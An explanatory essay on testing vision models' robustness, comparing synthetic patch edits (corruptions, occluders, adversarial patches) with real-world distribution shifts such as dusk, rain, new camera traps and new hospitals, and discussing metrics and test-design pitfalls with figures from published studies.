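# Synthetic Patch Perturbations and Real-World Distribution Shift in Testing the Robustness of Vision Models

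## Background: patch edits, real-world shifts and the uses of a robustness score

A robustness test measures how much a vision model's accuracy falls when its input differs from the images it was trained on. A patch perturbation changes one or more regions of an image and leaves every other pixel as it was. Patch tests are among the easiest robustness tests to run. The tester alters a region of each photograph in a labeled set and counts the model's new errors.

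Suppose a company builds a road-sign detector, a program that finds and names signs in camera images. Its engineers paste a grey square over part of each sign in a few thousand clear photographs, and the detector still gets nine signs in ten right. The detector is then used in a car, where dusk makes the whole image darker and noisier, rain adds streaks and reflections, and a round sign across a junction looks like a thin ellipse because it is seen at an angle. The pasted squares reproduced none of these changes, so the detector may or may not still get nine signs in ten right on the road.

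Measurements on real roads differ even in the direction of the change. Mishra and Lone (2025), in *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, photographed Indian roads at night, with glare, rain, motion blur and signs partly hidden by foliage. On these photographs they compared copies of one detector, YOLO-TS, that differed only in training data. The copy trained only on daytime images scored 5.31% in mean average precision, and the copy trained on night images scored 92.06%. This metric rewards finding signs without false alarms, and a predicted box counts as a hit if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. The daytime-trained copy did very poorly at night, but both figures come from night photographs, so the gap compares two training sets and does not measure a drop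 from day to night.

*Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested a system on more than 2,500 hours of Qualcomm's own driving data and found that it missed a smaller share of signs in low light and rain. The system missed 0.67% of signs by day, 0.36% at dusk and dawn, and 0.17% at night. In moderate rain it missed 0.34%, against 0.52% in clear weather. Lazar and colleagues suggest that signs reflect the headlights against a dark background, and that slower night driving gives the system more frames per sign. The system also combines the camera with lidar (laser ranging) and follows each sign from frame to frame, which a test on single photographs can't imitate. The night figure is probably too low, since the people checking the labels also struggle to see distant signs in the dark, and Lazar and colleagues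 treat it as a lower bound. Even so, the assumption that dusk and rain make signs harder to detect can be wrong for a particular system.

### The formula and the three patch families

One line describes every patch perturbation:

x' = (1 − m) * x + m * p

Here x is the original image as a grid of pixel values, p is the patch content, and m is the mask, a grid of the same size that is 1 inside the altered region and 0 outside it. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the formula returns the patch where m is 1 and the original image where m is 0. Some testers soften an edge with a mask value of 0.5, which averages the two. For example, an image pixel of brightness 200 and a patch pixel of 50 give 125. Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) built the *ImageNet-Patch* benchmark on this formula, with patches of 50 by 50 pixels on images of 224 by 224, about 5% of the area.

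The three families of patch differ in where p comes from.

In a natural patch corruption, p is a copy of the region's original pixels with noise, blur or simulated fog applied. The tester leaves the rest of the image unchanged and doesn't use the model to create the corruption. "Natural" refers to the type of damage, though the image is still edited.

An occluder hides part of the object. It can be a grey square or a cut-out picture of leaves, and p then does not depend on what was underneath. A real branch in front of a real sign is also an occluder, although no formula is involved. A patch pasted onto a finished image is a digital overlay, even if the tester rotated or scaled it first.

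An adversarial patch is made by searching for pixels that make a model fail. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) filled a region of the image with random noise, then adjusted it in up to 10,000 small steps to make the correct answer less probable. Pintor and colleagues instead optimised the patch to produce a chosen wrong answer, and randomly rotated and shifted it during the search so that it would still work when its position changed. Such a patch is close to a worst case for the model, whereas real-world changes such as weather are not optimised to cause errors. The patch also covers part of the image, so some of the harm it does is ordinary occlusion. Pintor and colleagues tested randomly generated patches as well, which partly separates the effect of occlusion from that of the optimised pixels.

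### The models under test

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter responds to a local pattern such as an edge or a corner. Later layers combine these responses into larger shapes, and the last layer turns them into a score for each class. ResNet is a widely used family of convolutional networks.

A vision transformer cuts the image into tiles, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each tile into a list of numbers. A mechanism called attention then computes, for every tile, how much weight to give each of the others when combining their information. (The literature calls the tiles patches too, which is a nuisance; a patch perturbation need not line up with them.)

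An object detector returns boxes, each with a class and a confidence score, while a classifier returns one label for the whole image. A detector can therefore go wrong in more ways than a classifier, by missing an object, misplacing its box or reporting an object that isn't there. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them, while one-stage detectors such as the YOLO series do both in a single pass.

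### What shifts in a distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it runs on. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines it as a difference between training and testing in the joint distribution P(x, y), the probability of each combination of image x and label y. This distribution can be factored as P(y|x)P(x) or as P(x|y)P(y), and types of shift are usually named according to which factor changed.

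- **The images change.** P(x) moves while the right label for any given image stays the same. This is covariate shift, and Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give as their example a model that learned from daytime images and runs at night.
- **The class frequencies change.** P(y) moves. A car that leaves town for the motorway passes fewer no-parking signs. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this prior probability shift; more recent work, such as the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), calls it label shift.
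- **The labels change meaning.** P(y|x) moves, which is concept shift. Mishra and Lone put broken signs and signs under pamphlets into a class of their own, "tampered". In a dataset without that class, the same photograph might carry the name of the sign underneath.

Researchers use the names in this list inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve covariate shift for problems in which the input causes the label, as when a cardholder's behaviour makes a transaction fraudulent. In road-sign recognition the label causes the input, because the sign determines what the photograph shows, so on a strict reading of their scheme dusk is a concept shift. Hodge and colleagues call it covariate shift, and the 2026 survey defines that term without a causal condition. For someone running a test, recording which quantities changed matters more than settling on a name.

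Several kinds of shift often occur together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such combinations aside because they judged them rarer and considered them impossible to solve. It seems doubtful that they are rarer for cars. Hodge and colleagues mention a vehicle developed for the European market encountering a Chinese sign, which could bring an unfamiliar image, an unfamiliar class and a different mix of signs at once.

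Shifts also differ in where the images come from. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the dataset uses only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness. Rendered and generated images also count as synthetic. A natural dataset isn't necessarily a representative sample of the world. For example, Mishra and Lone excluded frames in which glare or blur left no sign discernible, which is sensible for a dataset but removes some of the worst viewing conditions on the road.

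A patch test is a narrow kind of synthetic shift. The tester edits a fixed set of photographs, changing only the pixels inside a mask, so the class frequencies stay the same. Each photograph normally keeps its original label.

### Counting the damage

Suppose a classifier identifies the sign in each of 1,000 cropped photographs and gets 900 right before the edit. After the edit, it gets 180 of those 900 wrong but gets 20 of the other 100 right by luck, so the new total is 740 correct.

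The accuracy drop is the accuracy before the edit minus the accuracy after it, here 90% minus 74%, or 16 percentage points. The fooling rate is the share of images classified correctly before the edit that are misclassified after it, here 180 out of 900, or 20%. It leaves out images the model already had wrong, including those it happened to get right after the edit. When Gu and colleagues compare two models, they count only images that both classified correctly before the edit.

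Attack success rate is the share of trials in which an adversarial patch causes the intended failure, so it depends heavily on what the attacker intended and which trials count. Suppose the attacker wanted the answer "speed limit 80" and got it on 27 of the 180 newly wrong images. The success rate is then 2.7% of all 1,000 trials, or 3% of the 900 that started out right. If the attacker only wanted some wrong answer, it is 20% of those 900. All three figures are legitimate, and a reader can't tell which one is being reported without its definition. The patches of Pintor and colleagues made one network, MobileNet, choose the class they aimed for on only 1.7% of images. By that measure alone the network would seem nearly immune, but the patches cut its accuracy from 73.7% to 54.1%.

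The accuracy drop can also be misleading. Taori and colleagues describe two hypothetical models, one that falls from 80% to 75% under shift and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model's drop is almost three times as large, but it is still more accurate under shift. To separate robustness from standard accuracy, they proposed effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy under shift beyond what its accuracy on the standard test set would predict.

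Detectors need different measures from these counts. Lazar and colleagues use an object miss ratio, the number of missed signs divided by the number human annotators marked. This ratio leaves out false alarms, which need to be measured separately.

### Three uses of a synthetic score

People run patch tests for different reasons, and a score can serve one of them well while being worthless for another.

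The most ambitious use of a robustness score is to predict the error rate on the road. A manufacturer wants to know how many signs per thousand the car will misread. The score must therefore match the real error rate, and someone must specify the roads. Lazar and colleagues report that their system missed 0.49% of signs overall, but 0.32% in towns and 1.16% on highways, so the same system would miss more than twice the overall share in a fleet that kept to highways. In a patch test, the tester chooses the mix of square sizes, positions and contents, which need not resemble the conditions in a year of driving. Only a field evaluation, a test of the complete system in its place of use, measures the rate directly.

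Ranking models asks for less. An engineer who must choose between detectors needs the better one to come out on top, and can live with scores that are all too high or all too low. Here are three invented models:

| Model | Errors in the patch test | Errors on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 25% |
| B | 20% | 38% |
| C | 30% | 60% |

The test ranks the three models correctly but understates all their error rates. No single offset or scaling factor would correct them, because the error rates on the road are higher by 15 points for A, 18 for B and 30 for C, and the ratios differ as well. An engineer who used the test to choose the best model would correctly pick A, but a safety officer who allows at most 20% errors would approve A and B, even though all three models exceed that limit on the road. A test can also estimate error rates closely and still rank models incorrectly. If two models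 have road error rates of 24% and 25%, a test can come within two points of both and still reverse their order.

Real data show a pattern close to the one in the invented table. Taori and colleagues compared the accuracy of 78 standard models on the ImageNet test set, a large collection of labelled photographs, with their accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later attempt to reproduce that set with new images. Every model did worse on the new photographs, but accuracy on the old set predicted accuracy on the new one almost perfectly. This shows that models can keep their ranking when their accuracy falls. However, the predictor was accuracy on unedited photographs, so the result is not evidence that a patch score would also predict the ranking.

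Different patch tests can rank the same models differently. Gu and colleagues trained a ResNet and a vision transformer of similar size with the same recipe. When they applied natural corruptions to 96 of the 196 tiles in each image, the fooling rate was 18.2% for the ResNet and 7.4% for the transformer. When they replaced a single tile with an adversarial patch, the rate was 30.6% for the ResNet and 61.5% for the transformer. Which model is more robust to patches therefore depends on the family of patch edits, and a ranking from one family shouldn't stand in for a ranking from the other.

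The remaining use, and the easiest for a synthetic test to serve, is finding a specific weakness. Gu and colleagues moved an adversarial patch around the image and found that a small ResNet failed mostly when the patch was near the centre, while a small transformer failed about equally often wherever it was. They traced the transformer's errors to its attention, which gave little weight to naturally corrupted tiles but far too much to the adversarial tile. Flattening the attention weights so that no single tile could dominate made the transformer harder to fool with adversarial patches. These findings didn't depend on how often adversarial patches occur in practice. In the same way, it would be useful to learn that the road-sign detector misreads speed limits whenever a square covers the first digit, even without knowing how often that digit is covered on real signs. The engineers could then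 look for real photographs in which mud or a branch covers the digit, to learn whether the fault matters outside the test. Finding no weakness would be weaker evidence, because the result would apply only to the squares that were tested.

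## Building a patch test and the choices that change its result

A tester chooses the photographs, the region to alter, what to put there and how much of it, then runs the models and scores the errors. Any of these choices can change which model looks more robust. Gu and colleagues' comparison of ResNets and vision transformers is a useful example because they varied several of these choices. The transformers cut each 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels, and the researchers measured most edits by the number of tiles altered.

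### Selecting the images and the models

For the corruption test, Gu and colleagues drew 10,000 ImageNet photographs at random from those that both models classified correctly. This keeps existing mistakes out of the comparison, but it also makes the test set easier than ImageNet as a whole and dependent on which two models are compared. Adding a weaker third model would shrink the shared set to still easier photographs, and the fooling rates of the first two would probably fall. To measure the error rate on unselected images, a tester should keep every photograph and report accuracy.

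Gu and colleagues also trained the models themselves, because published ResNets and transformers differ in their training data and in details of the training recipe that affect robustness. In a side experiment on small images, a ResNet18 trained with one rescaling method, weight standardisation, had a fooling rate of 51.3% under an adversarial patch. Adding a second method, group normalisation, raised the rate to 71.1%, although accuracy on clean images barely changed (93.6% and 93.8%). They therefore used the same recipe for the two models in the main comparison, ResNet50 and the transformer DeiT-small, which reached 78.79% and 79.85% accuracy on clean images. Someone who only wants to pick the better of two downloaded models can skip this step, but then can't attribute the difference in robustness to the architecture.

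The test images should also be ones the model needs. Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can sometimes answer without using the image. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested models on two sets of questions, with and without the images. Removing the images lowered accuracy by an average of 46.7 percentage points on MMBench, where most answers depend on the picture, but by only 11.9 points on MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions. One small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, lost just 7.1 points on MMMU-Pro without images, and its accuracy went up in 74.4% of the settings in which the images were damaged. Those gains are not evidence of robustness, because the model was hardly using the images.

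### Choosing the region

A random patch position for each image suits a test of average harm. A fixed position is easier to reproduce but can favour one architecture. Gu and colleagues found that ResNets failed mostly when an adversarial patch was near the centre, where the object usually is in ImageNet photographs. To check whether the object's position explained this, they repeated the test on photographs with the object in a corner. The ResNet still failed most often with the patch in the centre, perhaps because central pixels feed into more of a convolutional network's later calculations. A test that always put the patch in the centre would make ResNets look worse than one that always put it in a corner, wherever the object was.

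For transformers, the result also depends on whether the patch aligns with the tile grid. The adversarial patch that fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images exactly filled one tile. When Gu and colleagues put a patch of the same size at a random position, where it usually straddled several tiles, the rate was 47.9%. Aligned patches suit studies of the mechanism, but a sticker in front of a camera would line up with the grid only by accident. Software that resizes or crops the image after the patch is added can also break the alignment without the tester noticing.

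The shape of the region can matter more than its area. Van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, tested versions of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which can label a photograph by comparing it with written class names. They took photographs of 18 kinds of vehicle and covered from 0% to 100% of the image with grey pixels, in steps of 5%. Some of the grey areas were contiguous, such as one that advanced from the left edge, or six vertical bars. Others were dispersed, either as "snow" (dots one to three pixels wide) or as "rain" (short streaks).

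Their score, the normalised area under the curve (NAUC), is the average accuracy over all levels of cover divided by the accuracy with nothing covered. A model whose accuracy fell to zero in a straight line would score 50%. PE-Core-ViT-L/14-336, a large transformer, scored 78.9% with contiguous occluders and 61.3% with dispersed ones. With about 80% of the image covered, its accuracy had fallen by 21.6 percentage points under the bars and 60.2 under the rain.

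A plausible reason is that a solid block leaves the rest of the vehicle intact, while scattered dots damage almost every tile. Heat maps of a smaller CLIP transformer are consistent with this explanation. Its activity stayed on the visible part of the vehicle as the grey area advanced, but began to drift into the background when rain covered only 20% of the image.

The size of the gap depends on how van Woerden and colleagues sorted the occluders. A fifth type, grid dropout, covered random cells of a 10 by 10 grid. They describe it as dispersed when they explain their method but count it as contiguous in the averages. If it moves to the dispersed group, the averages become about 80% and 66%, and the gap shrinks from 17.6 points to about 13.5 but stays in the same direction.

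The choice of shape also affects comparisons between models. Two of the original CLIP models, one convolutional and one a transformer, both had 34.8% accuracy on uncovered photographs. Under the advancing grey area, their NAUCs were nearly equal, at 72.2% and 74.8%. Under snow, the convolutional model scored 38.2% and the transformer 60.0%, a gap that a test using only the grey area would have missed.

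### Choosing what goes into the region

#### Plain fills

A grey or black fill is easy to apply and repeat, and testers often use one to represent missing information. But the fill also adds a dark shape with sharp edges, which the model may classify instead of the object. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 by 16 squares in ImageNet photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. As the number of squares grew, the predictions became concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. With a quarter of the image black, most of the changed predictions had little to do with the original object. Predictions also changed quickly when the least important squares were blacked out first, which suggests that the black squares caused many of the errors, more than the loss of information did.

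This fault is fairly easy to spot. The tester lists the wrong answers and checks whether a few classes account for most of them, particularly classes that resemble the mask. The tester can also repeat the test with another fill, although a different colour doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Jain and colleagues tried several fills and block shapes and reached similar conclusions. Grey dots could cause the same bias, so some of the harm that van Woerden and colleagues measured under snow may come from the speckled pattern itself. Their experiment used only one shade of grey and can't separate the pattern's effect from the rest of the harm.

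Jain and colleagues found two ways to reduce the bias. A transformer can process an image with some tiles left out of its input, and when they did this, their transformer mostly kept its original answer or gave a related one. Training the ResNet on images with half the squares blacked out also made it far more stable. Both methods suit tests of which parts of an image a model relies on. They suit robustness tests less well, because a branch in front of a camera doesn't remove tiles from the model's input, and retraining on black squares produces a different model from the one being tested. For a robustness test, it makes more sense to fill the region with something that could plausibly be there, and to treat the difference between pasted and real occluders as a separate question.

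#### Natural corruption and adversarial patches

Gu and colleagues compared two other kinds of content. For natural patch corruption they applied 15 types of damage, each at its strongest setting, to randomly chosen tiles, and averaged the results. For adversarial patches they ran a separate search for each image and position. The fooling rates were:

| Content | Tiles altered | Share of image | ResNet50 | DeiT-small |
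|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural corruption | 32 | 16% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| Natural corruption | 96 | 49% | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| Natural corruption | 160 | 82% | 43.4% | 22.1% |
| Natural corruption | 196 | 100% | 49.8% | 38.9% |
| Adversarial patch | 1 | 0.5% | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| Adversarial patch | 2 | 1% | 59.3% | 95.4% |
| Adversarial patch | 4 | 2% | 87.2% | 100% |

The reversal between natural corruption and adversarial patches holds at every size in the table. Gu and colleagues' explanation, that attention gives damaged tiles too little weight to matter and an adversarial tile too much, rests on how the model computes the weights. In each layer, a tile's new content is a weighted sum of the content of all tiles. The weight that tile i gives to tile j is

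α_ij = exp(Z_ij / T) / Σ_k exp(Z_ik / T)

where Z_ij is a score for how relevant tile j is to tile i, and T is normally 1. The exponential exaggerates differences between scores. Suppose 195 tiles have a score of 0 and an adversarial tile has a score of 8. The adversarial tile then receives 94% of the weight, and the other 195 share the remaining 6%. If T is 2, its weight falls to 22%. Raising T is how Gu and colleagues flattened the attention, and it cost little clean accuracy.

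The evidence is better for the adversarial half of this account. MLP-Mixer, a network that cuts images into the same kind of tiles but has no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.36%, close to that of ResNet50. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to small windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. The weakness against adversarial patches therefore seems specific to attention that spans the whole image, rather than common to all transformers. A direct measurement gives weaker support. The pixel with the strongest influence on the wrong answer lay inside the patch in 9.63% of cases for DeiT-small and 0.25% for ResNet50. That difference is large, but even for DeiT-small the pixel was outside the patch about 90% of the time.

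For natural corruption, Gu and colleagues relied on looking at example images, and they had to use different kinds of display for the transformer and the ResNet. Attention to clean tiles also cannot explain all of DeiT-small's advantage, because DeiT-small still made fewer errors when all 196 tiles were damaged, as the table's last row for natural corruption shows. Attention may well explain part of it, since the ResNet's fooling rate was 2.5 times as high as DeiT-small's with 96 damaged tiles and only 1.3 times as high with 196.

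The limited results on newer models agree with the finding on natural perturbations. In the CLIP study, the transformers were more robust to scattered occluders than a convolutional network of similar size, and van Woerden and colleagues likewise attribute this to attention across the whole image. They did not test adversarial patches. Saxena and colleagues found that recent vision-language models tolerated JPEG compression well but did badly when an edit moved or resampled pixels. They suspect that such edits disrupt the patterns a transformer relies on inside each tile. An average over 15 kinds of corruption, like the one in the table, would hide such differences, so testers should report each kind separately as well.

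#### Precomputed adversarial patches

A separate search for every image and model is slow and needs access to the model's internal calculations. Pintor and colleagues built ImageNet-Patch to avoid this search. They prepared ten patches in advance, each designed to make a model give one particular answer, such as "banana" or "electric guitar", and pasted each patch onto the same 5,000 photographs. Anyone can then run a model on the resulting 50,000 images as on any other test set.

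The benchmark applies a random affine transformation, a geometric change such as a shift, rotation or scaling, to each patch. The patch can rotate by up to 22.5 degrees and move up to 68 pixels from the centre along each axis, but its size stays the same. Random placement keeps the result from depending on a single position, but it leaves out other variation a printed patch would meet, such as changes in lighting and oblique viewing angles.

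Pintor and colleagues optimised the patches jointly on three older networks, AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet, so that the patches would also work on models they had not been optimised on. The patches do transfer to such models, but they are less effective. ResNet18 and GoogLeNet both classify 69.7% of the clean photographs correctly. With the patches, accuracy fell to 28.9% for ResNet18 and 46.9% for GoogLeNet, which was not used in the optimisation. The patches caused ResNet18 to predict the intended class on 43.1% of images, compared with 9.0% for GoogLeNet. The two networks differ in design, so imperfect transfer may not explain the whole gap, but a ranking that included the three source networks would be unfair to them.

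A transferred patch gives a rough estimate of the worst case, since a successful search on the model under test would normally find a more harmful patch of the same size. High accuracy on ImageNet-Patch can therefore mean that a model resists adversarial patches, or only that these ten don't work well on it. A tile-sized patch made for one of Gu and colleagues' four models fooled another at most 2.2% of the time, so all four would have misleadingly passed a test that relied on transferring those patches. Pintor and colleagues made their patches more general but still describe the benchmark as a preliminary check. Low accuracy on it is informative if a plain patch does less damage, but a model with high accuracy still needs a test fitted to it.

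The plain-patch comparison is worth running in any case. Across 127 models, Pintor and colleagues found that accuracy on clean photographs closely predicted accuracy under randomly generated patches, but was a weaker predictor of accuracy under optimised ones. Models trained on deliberately perturbed images did better under the optimised patches than their clean accuracy would suggest, although their advantage was smaller than against the type of attack they had trained for. Optimised patches can therefore reveal differences between models that random patches mostly do not.

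### Setting size and severity

An edit that is too weak or too strong can't show which model is more robust. In Gu and colleagues' test, four naturally corrupted tiles hardly affected either model. Four adversarial tiles fooled DeiT-small on every image, so that setting couldn't have distinguished it from an even weaker transformer. A short pilot at several edit sizes shows where errors begin and where they level off, and most of the test settings should lie between those points. If the test is meant to represent a particular hazard, the sizes should come from measurements of that hazard, even if the models are then hard to tell apart.

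The area covered is a poor scale for comparing different kinds of content. One adversarial tile covering 0.5% of the image fooled DeiT-small more often than the strongest natural corruption of the whole image did. Severity labels such as "low" and "high" can mislead in the same way. *VLM-RobustBench*, a large benchmark published in March 2026, is an example. Saxena and colleagues collected 49 types of alteration, including noise, blur, weather, rotation and three kinds of occluder. They applied 42 at low, middle and high severity and the other seven, such as a vertical flip, in a single form, for a total of 133 settings. Most of these alter the whole image rather than a patch of it. They tested 11 openly available models from four families, nine of them in the main comparison.

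Visual severity did not predict error across types of perturbation. The mildest glass blur, which makes a picture look as if seen through textured glass, lowered the nine models' MMBench scores by 8.1 points on average. The strongest JPEG compression lowered scores by 0.3 points for the Qwen family and 0.6 for the InternVL family. Severity predicted harm better within a single type. Even so, Saxena and colleagues found that a milder setting did more harm than the next stronger one in 30.2% of cases on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. The average rank correlation between severity and harm, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.71 on MMBench and 0.34 on MMMU-Pro. They call severity a "weak predictor" of difficulty, which fits MMMU-Pro better than MMBench.

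Even 56.1% is better than chance, because three unequal results in random order would break the expected sequence five times in six (83%). The count also includes tiny reversals. MMMU-Pro contributed 532 questions, so one answer changes the score by 0.19 points and can turn an orderly sequence into a violation. Saxena and colleagues argue that the reversals are real behaviour because every edit was reproducible, but reproducible edits don't remove the chance variation that comes from sampling questions.

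Glass blur is a more convincing reversal. Its harm fell steadily as severity rose, from 7.0 to 5.6 to 4.1 points for the Qwen models and from 9.8 to 8.3 to 7.1 for the InternVL models. In the benchmark's published settings for glass blur, only the blur width changes with severity. A wider blur may partly hide the scrambled pixels that make this effect harmful, though Saxena and colleagues did not test that. A tester who finds such a reversal should check the edited images and the settings before attributing it to the model.

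### Running the test

Every model should receive the same edited images. Saxena and colleagues derived the random numbers for each edit from the question's position in the dataset, so an occluder landed in the same place for all models. Running the photographs through the editing software with an empty mask is a useful check before the real run. If accuracy differs from that on the original files, the software is changing more than the masked region, for example by recompressing the image when saving it.

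Identical edits make a comparison fair, but one set of random positions is only one sample. Repeating the test with new positions shows how much the score depends on them. Van Woerden and colleagues ran each evaluation once, on roughly 30 test photographs for each of 18 classes. With about 540 photographs, an accuracy near 80% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way from the choice of photographs alone. That margin is too small to explain the large gap between snow and solid blocks, but it makes small differences doubtful, such as the two-point difference in NAUC between the advancing grey area and grid dropout.

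### Scoring the result

Dividing by clean accuracy, as NAUC does, can make an improved model look worse. Van Woerden and colleagues trained one CLIP model further on the vehicle photographs, either in its last layer only or in all layers. Multiplying the NAUC by the clean accuracy gives back the average accuracy over all levels of snow:

| Version | Clean accuracy | NAUC under snow | Average accuracy under snow |
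|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| Last layer trained | 84.0% | 36.0% | 30.2% |
| All layers trained | 93.3% | 44.5% | 41.5% |

The original model ranks as the most robust of the three by NAUC, although the fully trained model was at least as accurate at every level of snow and almost any user would prefer it. The model with only its last layer trained did get worse, scoring 43.1% with 30% of the image covered, compared with 49.1% for the original. A plot of accuracy against the amount of cover shows this difference between the two trained models, but the NAUC alone does not. The NAUC also gives equal weight to every level of cover from 0% to 100%, including a completely grey image on which any model can only guess. If the cover in use rarely exceeds 40%, the average should stop at 40%.

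A patch test should count answers that become correct after an edit separately, because they offset new errors and make the drop in accuracy understate the edit's effect. With high-severity image damage on MMMU-Pro, the models tested by Saxena and colleagues switched from right to wrong on 4.47% of all questions and from wrong to right on 2.82%, so accuracy fell by only 1.65 points. The models had originally answered about 36% of the questions correctly, so the fooling rate, the share of those correct answers that became wrong, was roughly 12%.

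## What a patch edit leaves out of a real-world shift

Few real-world shifts are confined to one region of an image, but the edit formula changes only the pixels inside the mask. A patch test therefore can't reveal errors that changes elsewhere in the image would cause. The edit also leaves the labels, the class frequencies, and the set's mix of distances, camera angles and cameras unchanged, so any difference between the scores before and after it comes from the masked region alone.

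### Several factors changing together

A camera trap is a fixed outdoor camera triggered by heat or motion. Ecologists often train a species classifier on photographs from existing traps and then use it at new ones, where the light, colours, camera angle, background, vegetation and mix of animals all differ at once. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets with natural shifts of this kind. Its camera-trap set has 203,029 photographs from 323 traps, with different traps used for training and testing.

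Koh and colleagues scored a standard convolutional network by macro F1, which combines missed animals and false identifications for each species and weights every species equally. The network scored 47.0 on new photographs from familiar camera traps and 31.0 on photographs from new traps. They suspect it had learned to expect particular species in particular places. *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, a later study of the same data, also found that some locations were strongly correlated with some species.

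Suppose that every training photograph of an ocelot comes from one camera trap beside a stream. A grey square over part of the ocelot leaves the stream in view, and the model may still answer "ocelot" because of the stream. At another trap with no stream, the model may fail. The patch test would therefore make the model look more robust than it is, wherever on the animal the tester put the square.

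Another of the datasets consists of small squares cut from microscope slides of lymph nodes, and the task is to decide whether the centre of each square contains tumour tissue. Hospitals differ in how they stain and scan slides and in which patients they treat. Accuracy was 93.2% on slides from the hospitals that supplied the training data, 84.9% at one new hospital and 70.3% at another, which Koh and colleagues had chosen because its slides looked the most different. To check whether that hospital's slides were simply harder, they moved one of its ten slides into the training data. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so a good part of the gap came from the lack of training data from that hospital.

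Those figures are now out of date. WILDS has since added unlabelled images but kept the labelled data and the metrics, so later scores are comparable with the originals. Wizwand, which compiles published benchmark results, lists a best macro F1 of 46 at new traps in *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, achieved in December 2022 by FLYP, a method that fine-tunes CLIP. For the new hospital, its *Medical Image Classification on Camelyon17 OOD WILDS (test)* lists 95.44%, achieved by a vision transformer in July 2024. Such lists can miss newer results, and these two don't show how the same models did at familiar sites, so the size of the remaining gaps is uncertain. The hospital score probably rose further because earlier work cited by Koh and colleagues identified staining as the main difference between hospitals, and a single factor is easier to train for than six. *WildIng*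 (2026) still describes current camera-trap models as highly sensitive to changes in the data, although it does so to introduce its own remedy.

Koh and colleagues included a dataset in WILDS only if the shift caused a large drop in performance. They left out, for example, a driving dataset in which moving to new locations did little harm to object recognition. WILDS therefore shows how severe a shift in many factors can be, but provides little evidence of how severe such shifts usually are.

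### Lens, sensor and image processing

A digital patch is added after the camera has processed the image. Light from a real sticker passes through the lens with the rest of the scene, and the camera sharpens and compresses it all together. A real object can also change pixels outside the area it covers, which a patch edit leaves unchanged. For example, a large white sticker can make the automatic exposure darken the whole picture, and a drop of water on the lens can spread the glare of a headlight across the frame.

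Even an edit of the whole image can leave out effects that the camera produces. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, tested detectors that inspect factory products for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They darkened photographs by multiplying every pixel by 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4, or shrank the picture by 5%, 10% or 15% as if the camera had moved back. They acknowledge that real low light also adds sensor noise and uneven illumination, which their dimming does not simulate.

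Darkening the bright photograph by multiplication doesn't add the noise that a photograph taken in dim light would have. The number of photons a pixel collects varies randomly by about the square root of the average. A pixel that collects 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%. With a twenty-fifth of the light, it collects about 400 and varies by about 20, or 5%, so the picture is five times as grainy relative to its brightness. Multiplying the bright photograph's pixel values by 1/25 shrinks the signal and the noise together, so the variation stays at 1%.

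These simple edits still made two detectors much worse at telling faulty products from good ones. Efe and Temizel report AUROC, the probability that a faulty product gets a higher anomaly score than a good one (guessing gives 50%). On a test set that mixed unaltered, darkened and shrunken photographs, CSAD's AUROC fell from 97.7% to 68.1% and SALAD's from 96.4% to 62.3%. Efe and Temizel's own classifier fell only from 93.2% to 92.5%, although its training had included neither edit. The large drops are useful warnings, but the small one doesn't establish that the classifier would cope with a failing lamp, and Efe and Temizel make no claim about real changes in lighting or camera position.

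Mixing the conditions caused some of SALAD's drop in performance. When Efe and Temizel scored each altered condition separately, SALAD averaged 85.6%. Within one condition it could still tell faulty products from good ones fairly well, but its anomaly scores shifted with the condition, so a good product in a dark picture could score higher than a faulty one in a bright picture. A patch test that reports each setting separately would miss this problem, which would affect a factory that uses one alarm threshold all day.

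### Class frequencies and labels

Suppose a camera-trap classifier gets 95% of empty photographs right and 60% of photographs with an animal. Its overall accuracy is 88% at a trap where 80% of the photographs are empty, but 70.5% at a trap where 30% are empty, even though its accuracy on each kind of photograph is the same at both. In WILDS, average accuracy was 62.7% on one group of new traps and 71.6% on another, partly because the first group had fewer empty photographs. The first group had the higher macro F1, at 37.4 compared with 31.0.

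The change in class frequencies is easier to correct for than the other omissions. A tester who reports accuracy for each class can reweight the patch scores to match the class frequencies at the new site. This correction assumes that each class looks the same at both sites, which is often false for camera traps.

Labels are harder to correct, because a patch can hide what the label describes. In the hospital dataset, a square is labelled as tumour if at least one pixel in its central region contains tumour tissue. A patch over that region could hide the only tumour tissue in the square, and the test would still count a prediction of "no tumour" as an error.

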